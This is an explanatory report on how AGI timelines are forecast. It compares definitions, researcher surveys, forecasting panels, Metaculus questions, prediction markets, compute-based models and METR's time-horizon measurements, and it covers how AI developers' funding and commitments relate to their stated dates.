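# How AGI timelines are forecast, and how developers' stated dates relate to funding and commitments

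## What an AGI date means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most economically valuable or cognitive work at least as well as people do. A "timeline" is a person's or group's view of when AGI, or some named step towards it, will arrive. AI researchers, forecasting websites, modellers and the companies that build AI all publish timelines, and their dates lie decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the non-profit research organisation RAND, found central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models built on trends in computing power, 2047 from a large survey of researchers, and one to four years from some leaders of AI companies.

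Some of that spread is plain disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But much of it arises because the speakers have different events in mind, or because one gives an even-odds date and another gives the earliest date that seems possible.

### The events people date

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, quotes a definition of AGI from as early as 1997. It came out of writing on international security and covered systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition that people now cite most comes from the Charter that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems have to beat people,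 where many looser definitions ask only that they match them. On the other hand they need to do so only for "most" work, and OpenAI gives neither a list of the work nor a share that would count as most. (A later agreement with Microsoft reportedly added a profit test of about $100 billion, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.)

Surveys of researchers mostly use a stricter target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined HLMI for its respondents as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked about full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

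Respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 but even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116. The two targets look nearly identical, since it is hard to see which occupation would remain if machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labour question lacked that instruction and came after a series of questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or assumed that employers must adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues make that last assumption when they describe full automation of labour as needing deployment as well as capability, but both of the survey's definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

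The abbreviation HLMI has been defined in several ways. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for "human-level machine intelligence", reached when machines perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Sarma and colleagues list another version, from older surveys, in which machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A date for HLMI means little unless the reader knows which definition the respondents were given.

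Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His late 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use every tool available to a person working at a computer, and it can complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks alone. It has no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. His definition also includes the developer's ability to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Some quantitative modellers use a similar target, AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

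Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers often quantified this change, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

The narrowest target on the list is the automated AI researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes it as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended). OpenAI distinguishes it from a "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Outside accounts describe the difference in other terms. Harvey (2025) writes in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's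 Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the researcher handles entire projects, and according to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions.

Going by the wording, the automated researcher should be the easiest target to reach, since it covers a single profession and keeps a supervisor. The Charter's AGI is harder, and HLMI is harder still because it covers all tasks and adds a condition on cost. Powerful AI doesn't fit into this order because it requires far more intellectual ability than the Charter's AGI, yet a developer could reach it while electricians and plumbers still outperform every machine. Transformative AI could come late if society is slow to use capable systems, or early if something well short of HLMI changes the economy. A system that automates most AI research might also shorten the wait for the other targets, which is one reason forecasters give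 such a narrow milestone so much attention.

### Capability, deployment and effect

Even with the definition of AGI settled, a date can refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues separate three. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

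Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct. For example, a developer's internal model could meet the Charter's definition of AGI in December 2030, but testing, regulation and a shortage of chips could keep it from most customers until 2033. Employers would then have to buy it, learn to trust it and reorganise their work around it, so employment statistics might not change dramatically until 2045.

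Gaps of that length have some historical support. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. But the comparison is an uncertain guide, because a software company can distribute a new model over the internet at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

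The plausible length of the gap also depends on the definition. The Charter does not mention price, so a system could meet its definition while costing far more per hour than the people it outperforms, and employers would then have good reason to wait. HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, so if it existed for fifteen years without a large effect on jobs, something else would have to be limiting it, such as law, public distrust or a lack of hardware. Survey dates can fall before the first stage, because Grace and colleagues counted an occupation as automatable once machines could be built to do it, whether or not anyone had built them.

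### One year, several meanings

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive has a probability distribution rather than a single date. The distribution divides 100% among all the years in which AGI might arrive, with some left for the possibility that it never does. The table shows an invented example, as it might look at the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
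|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 3% | 5% |
| 2029 | 5% | 10% |
| 2030 | 7% | 17% |
| 2031 | 8% | 25% |
| 2032 | 6% | 31% |
| 2033 | 5% | 36% |
| 2034 | 4% | 40% |
| 2035 | 3% | 43% |
| 2036 | 3% | 46% |
| 2037 | 2% | 48% |
| 2038 | 2% | 50% |
| 2039 to 2068 | 1% a year | 80% by the end of 2068 |
| After 2068, or never | 20% in all | |

The median date is 2038, because the chance of arrival reaches 50% by the end of that year. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2031, although the forecaster gives that year only an 8% chance. The 10% date is 2029. Without changing their mind, the forecaster could tell one interviewer that AGI may come as early as 2029, another that 2031 is the most likely year, and a third that the odds are even by 2038. The mode falls before the median because the distribution is lopsided, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late. The forecast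 has no average date because it includes a chance that AGI never arrives, and "never" cannot be averaged with years.

The date by which a forecast gives AGI a 10% chance can be decades earlier than its median date. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 10% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2027 and the median was 2047. For full automation of labour, the 10% date was 2037 and the median was 2116, 79 years later. An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a wide gap for full automation of labour, with a 10% chance after 20 years and a 50% chance after 122. Comparing one person's 10% date with another's median can therefore make two people with the same forecast appear to disagree by decades.

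Public statements often give only the earliest plausible date. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that it could also take much longer. He attached no probability to 2026, so readers can't place it on a curve like the one above or infer much about his median. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition of powerful AI, and Fortune (2026) also summarised his timing as an earliest date, "as soon as the next one to two years".

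OpenAI's Charter contains a more exact condition, though no date. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", meaning that the other project's median date would be less than two years away.

### Forecasts, targets, promises and programmes

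Dated statements can also serve different purposes. A forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is by a given date, whether or not the speaker is working to bring it about. A target is a date that an organisation sets for its own work, with no stated probability of meeting it. A product promise is a company's commitment to deliver something specific to customers or partners by a date. A research programme is organised work on a question when nobody knows in advance what the result will be or when it will come.

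A developer's target date for AGI may not be the date they expect to reach it. If the invented forecaster above ran a company, they could reasonably push their engineers to aim for 2028 while believing they had only a 5% chance of succeeding by then.

In practice, the categories are hard to separate. OpenAI writes that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal in October 2025, he said "We think it is plausible", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. That is closer to a forecast, but a very weak one, because something can be plausible and still improbable. The Information, a technology news outlet, called the same goal a "very specific prediction", although it had a specific date but no stated probability.

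### Who gives dates, and how developers pay their way

Four groups issue most of the dates. Researchers give theirs in surveys. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and cautioned that being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine many forecasters' estimates. Modellers derive dates from assumptions, such as when developers will have as much computing power as the human brain is estimated to use. The heads of AI companies give dates in public statements. They know about unreleased systems that the other groups cannot see, but they also run businesses that need a great deal of outside money.

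OpenAI has long had that need. In their post *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever restated the company's definition of AGI and announced a new legal structure, intended in particular to raise more capital.

Anthropic now provides the most detailed account of such a company's finances, because it filed a registration statement for a share offering (an S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use its models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, and revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Computing is the largest expense, and much of that spending is for future models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, less than a third of computing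 spending in that half-year went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

Developers sell equity to fund spending that their revenue does not cover. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering of $81.3 billion and private placements of $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The private buyers included Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, all suppliers to the AI industry.

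The cloud companies both fund Anthropic and sell it services. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, and Anthropic is to spend about $114.5 billion with Google in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

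Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to its amended filing of November 2026. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Some of the commitments run as late as 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Many require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

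OpenAI is still private, so less is public. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters report, based on an unnamed source, that OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI was then seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and could list its shares from 2027.

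## Dates from surveys, panels and forecasting markets

Surveys, expert panels, forecasting websites and betting markets turn many people's judgements into a single date. The organisers decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine the answers, and some of those choices can move the date by a decade or more.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round drew the most answers. For that round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 92% of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid particularly attracting people with strong views about AGI. An offer of $50 substantially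 increased replies in a pilot, so the organisers extended it to everyone. Fifteen percent of the people with working addresses replied.

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came in two forms. In the fixed-probability form, respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year form, they gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last period was 50 years. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the organisers kept it so that the rounds stayed comparable.)

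Either form yields three points on a curve that shows the chance that HLMI has arrived by each future year. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each respondent's three points. It gives the chance of arrival within t years as

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. The term in front of the integral scales the total to 100%. Fitting means finding the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the respondent's answers. Because only two numbers can be adjusted to match three points, the curve will often miss slightly. It also climbs towards 100% for every respondent, so it cannot represent the belief that HLMI will never arrive. When a respondent in 2023 wrote "never", the organisers entered 100 million years.

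They then averaged the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. If three respondents gave probabilities of 90%, 20% and 10% for 2050, the mean would be 40%, although the middle respondent gave only 20%. The headline date may therefore be far from the year in which most respondents' own curves reach 50%.

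### Four rounds of answers

The results of the fourth round came out in September 2026, almost two years after the respondents answered. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents.

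| Round | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the roughly fourteen months before October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who received the fixed-probability form in each year and found a difference of about 12 years, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17. The change in the sample doesn't explain the shift either. The 2023 round added four venues to the two conferences surveyed in 2022, but its respondents from the old and new venues gave HLMI dates only about three months apart.

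Respondents in 2016 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and those in 2023 gave the same chance by 2027. The 10% date therefore moved two years later, while the median date moved 14 years earlier.

Portfolio points out that the forecast wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 years in the 2016 round to 18 in the 2024 round. Eight years of that drop are the time that passed between the rounds, and the other 19 come from changed opinion. The answers date from December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out, so the 2042 forecast is a poor guide to what the same researchers would answer today.

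Each survey round draws a new sample, so a change in the forecast date could come from people who changed their minds or from new respondents who already held different views. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* checked this on a small scale by returning to some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their date for even odds of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the shift to be statistically significant, but it gives no sign that individual researchers were coming to expect HLMI sooner in those years.

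### How wording changes the answer

The two forms of the HLMI question should give the same date, because both ask for points on the same probability curve. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) with the fixed-probability form and 2057 (34 years away) with the fixed-year form. The headline date of 2047 combines the two. The organisers assigned the forms at random, so the 17-year gap comes from the wording and from how the curves were built from the answers. The gap is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

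Some of the gap may come from the curve fitting. If a respondent gets the fixed-year form and gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years, their even-odds date has to be estimated by extending the gamma curve beyond the last period in the question. In the fixed-probability form, the respondent states that date directly.

This problem affects the trend between rounds less than it affects the dates. Grace and colleagues used the same two question forms each time, and even the longer of the two 2023 results was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift a date by 10 to 15 years within one definition, but they consider the general movement towards earlier dates across the field robust.

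Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a far larger effect on the dates. The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labour narrowed in the 2024 round but was still 56 years. Respondents' dates for single occupations are also hard to reconcile with their HLMI date. In 2023, the dates with a 50% chance of automating the work of surgeons and of AI researchers were both later than the equivalent date for machines that can do every task.

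A third approach, first used in the 2016 survey, infers a date from respondents' estimates of past progress. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area in the 2023 answers would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation of labour, but it only weakly supports the HLMI date. Nobody knows what share of research areas must reach human level before machines can do everything, and most respondents said that progress in their area had sped up, which would make 19 years too long.

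When a survey defines AGI more loosely, some respondents can say that it already exists. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. About two thirds therefore expected AGI to exist by late 2031.

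The gap between that poll and the AI Impacts date of 2042 has several possible causes. Cybernews ran its poll almost two years later and set a much lower bar than HLMI, one that current systems could meet if they were broad and competent. The poll was also tiny. Each respondent picked only one period, so the result measures how many people hold each view but not how sure they are.

### Who answers

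About one in seven of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low response rate does not bias the results if respondents and non-respondents hold similar views. To test this, the organisers looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not.

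Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, so fuller participation from Asia would probably have made the headline date slightly earlier. Most other traits had no significant link with the date. There was little sign that enthusiasts dominated the survey, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

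Such checks can't measure the views of people who never answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. His complaint was about the questions on human extinction, but a researcher who abandons the questionnaire because of those gives no date for HLMI either. In *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, Grace argues that people have underestimated how robust the method is, perhaps partly because the organisers described the 2022 survey too briefly.

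Self-selection was a more obvious problem in earlier surveys. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013 that received 170 answers. Walsh notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of them came from people at a conference on AGI, the group most likely to respond, and only 29 from the most cited researchers in AI. AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who published at its chosen venues.

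That choice now leaves a gap, because the leading AI companies publish less at those venues. The organisers of the 2024 round think the companies' staff are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. If the two groups differ on dates in the same way, the surveys report later dates than the field as a whole would give. But the company researchers may also be wrong, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company that is trying to build it.

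### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people about AI every month. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have predicted past events unusually well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping the full spectrum of expert and public views.

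Because the members stay the same, FRI can tell whether they have changed their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked them to rate the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. AI developed quickly in the nine months between, but the average ratings of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times rose only modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters.

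*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers to a question about AGI asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For this question, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

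Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panellists then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

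Without that assumption, the experts' date is later than 2050. The chance of AGI by a given year is the chance that it arrives before 2100 multiplied by the chance that, if so, it has arrived by that year:

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.80 × 62.5% = 50%. Because 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, a straight line between them puts the experts' unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the same arithmetic gives an overall chance of 40% by 2047 and a median somewhat after that. These are approximations, because the median probability and the median year probably come from different panellists.

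The result is surprising next to the AI Impacts date of 2042. FRI's definition excludes physical work and allows a high price, which should make it easier to meet than HLMI. But it also requires the system to be on sale, whereas HLMI need only be feasible, and most of the panel must agree that the system qualifies. The forecast is therefore partly about the panel's opinion. If sceptics on the panel take five years to accept that a system is AGI, the date moves five years later without any change in the technology. A vote does have the practical advantage of settling a question that no single test could.

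### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone who signs up and rewards them with points and reputation instead of money. On a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability distribution over possible dates and can revise it at any time. The site combines these distributions into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The date quoted in headlines is the median of the combined distribution.

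Its forecasters mostly give their dates for AGI on two questions, and the written resolution criteria decide what those dates mean. The first question is about "weakly general AI". It resolves when developers have publicly announced a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges in a typed conversation that it is human;
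- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

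The second question is about the "first general AI system", and its conditions are harder:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine;
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a large set of exam questions compiled by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
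- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

Grace and colleagues report that the median on the second question fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in January 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe a longer decline on both questions, from about 50 years ahead to about five as of 2025. Since then, the forecast dates have stopped getting earlier or have moved later. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the second question, with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for weakly general AI, with about 1,800. Forecasters on the second question expected a wait of about six years in both January 2025 and July 2026.

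Neither list of conditions defines AGI. A machine could meet all four conditions on the harder list and still be unable to run a small business or learn a new job. A system that outperformed every accountant, lawyer and programmer would not resolve the harder question until somebody connected it to a robot that could build the model car. The date also depends on whichever condition developers meet last, which may have little to do with intelligence. Large language models learn from web text that is likely to contain more than ten SAT exams, so a company would have to train a model specially, or prove what was in the data, to meet the SAT condition on the weaker list. Companies have little commercial reason to do so, or to spend money on a 1984 Atari game.

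People will usually agree on whether an event has met specific conditions, whereas they could argue for years over whether machines do "most economically valuable work". But such conditions also narrow the forecast, so a reader who quotes the August 2028 date as a forecast for AGI is quoting a forecast for four particular tests.

### Markets with money at stake

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens by a deadline. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is 45% expects to gain 15 cents by buying the contract, and the purchase pushes the price up. Prices for several deadlines give a distribution of dates. If "AGI by the end of 2028" trades at 12 cents and "AGI by the end of 2030" at 27 cents, the prices imply a 15% chance that AGI arrives in 2029 or 2030.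 The median date is the deadline at which the price would reach 50 cents, so a market has no median if its contract with the latest deadline trades at 27 cents. Manifold works similarly but uses play money.

In theory, the chance to profit attracts well-informed people to forecasting markets and makes them more careful than survey respondents, who lose nothing by guessing. This works best when bets settle quickly. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives within five years trades at 15 cents, and a well-informed trader puts the chance at only 5%. The trader can bet against AGI for 85 cents and expect to get back 95 cents on average, a return of a little over 2% a year on money that is locked up for five years and could all be lost. If a government bond pays 4%, the trader will buy the bond instead, and the price will stay at 15 cents, three times what the best-informed people think the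 contract is worth. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes.

AGI can also distort the price in the opposite direction, by keeping it too low. People who expect AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, have little use for winnings collected afterwards, so they may hold back from buying even when the contract looks cheap to them. Nobody can measure either effect from the price alone, so a long-dated AGI contract at 15 cents is compatible with a wide range of beliefs.

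When a market has few traders and the standing offers on a contract total a few hundred dollars, one person with a strong opinion can move the price by ten cents or more, and the profit from correcting it may be too small to justify an afternoon's research. A sudden price change may therefore reflect a single bet. The contract terms matter as much as they do on Metaculus. A contract that pays out when a named company announces AGI is partly a bet on the company's publicity. Its price can rise because traders expect an announcement, even if they don't expect the system to qualify as AGI.

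## Dates from models and trend lines

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI instead of asking people for one. They pick something that grows at a measurable rate, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Then they decide how much of it AGI requires and work out when it will reach that amount. Readers can check the arithmetic and replace any number they disagree with. But choosing the amount required often takes as much judgement as answering a survey.

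### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model of this kind and circulated it in 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. To forecast when transformative AI would arrive, she estimated how much computation a developer would need to train it with 2020 algorithms, and when one could afford that much.

Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra based her estimates, or anchors, on biology. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a person who has lived for a billion seconds (about 32 years) has done 10²⁴. This was her lowest anchor, and she gave it a weight of 5%. The highest, with a weight of 10%, was the work of all animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ calculations. Most of the weight went to estimates in between, for training a neural network roughly as powerful as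 a brain. These depend heavily on how long the network must act before it gets feedback, because training takes far more computation when feedback comes after a year than when it comes after a second. Cotra combined the weighted anchors into a probability distribution.

She calculated the affordable amount by multiplying three quantities:

effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

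Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy twice as many calculations about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until the size of the economy limited it. The forecast date is when the computation this spending can buy exceeds the computation needed. Her median was about 2050.

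The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. As a simplified example, suppose that developers could afford 10²⁴ calculations in 2020 and that training needs 10³³, a billion times more, or about 30 doublings. At roughly Cotra's rates, hardware contributes 0.4 doublings a year, algorithms 0.4 and spending 0.5, so developers could afford the training after 23 years, in 2043. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is equivalent to 1.5 doublings a year. Using that rate for algorithms and leaving the others unchanged moves the date to 2032.

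Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022, only partly because of data. She had also decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation, which lowered the requirement. The lifetime anchor, taken literally, was too low. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, twenty times the lifetime figure, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy. The middle anchors are much harder to test, because nobody can measure what the training requires until someone has done it.

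### How METR measures a time horizon

Later modellers have relied more on what AI systems can already do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The longest task takes 30 hours. A computer scores all the tasks.

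To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so it relied on researchers' estimates.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

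p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would have a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon does not have even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

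Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240). They trust the growth rate more than any single horizon, because tasks that were unusually easy for AI would make every model's horizon too long but hardly change the growth rate.

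### Recent readings and the 16-hour limit

METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and for those released since 2024 it was 89 days. Most of the new horizons were within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, to 3 hours 34 minutes. Based on METR's data file, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

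In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. When METR added the result to its tracker in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, few of which are that long. If a model completes most of the tasks, its curve falls to 50% beyond most of the data, and a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can change the estimated horizon substantially.

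METR published its next set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did poorly when the work needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

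### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster who knows the current horizon, the horizon required and the doubling time can calculate a date:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

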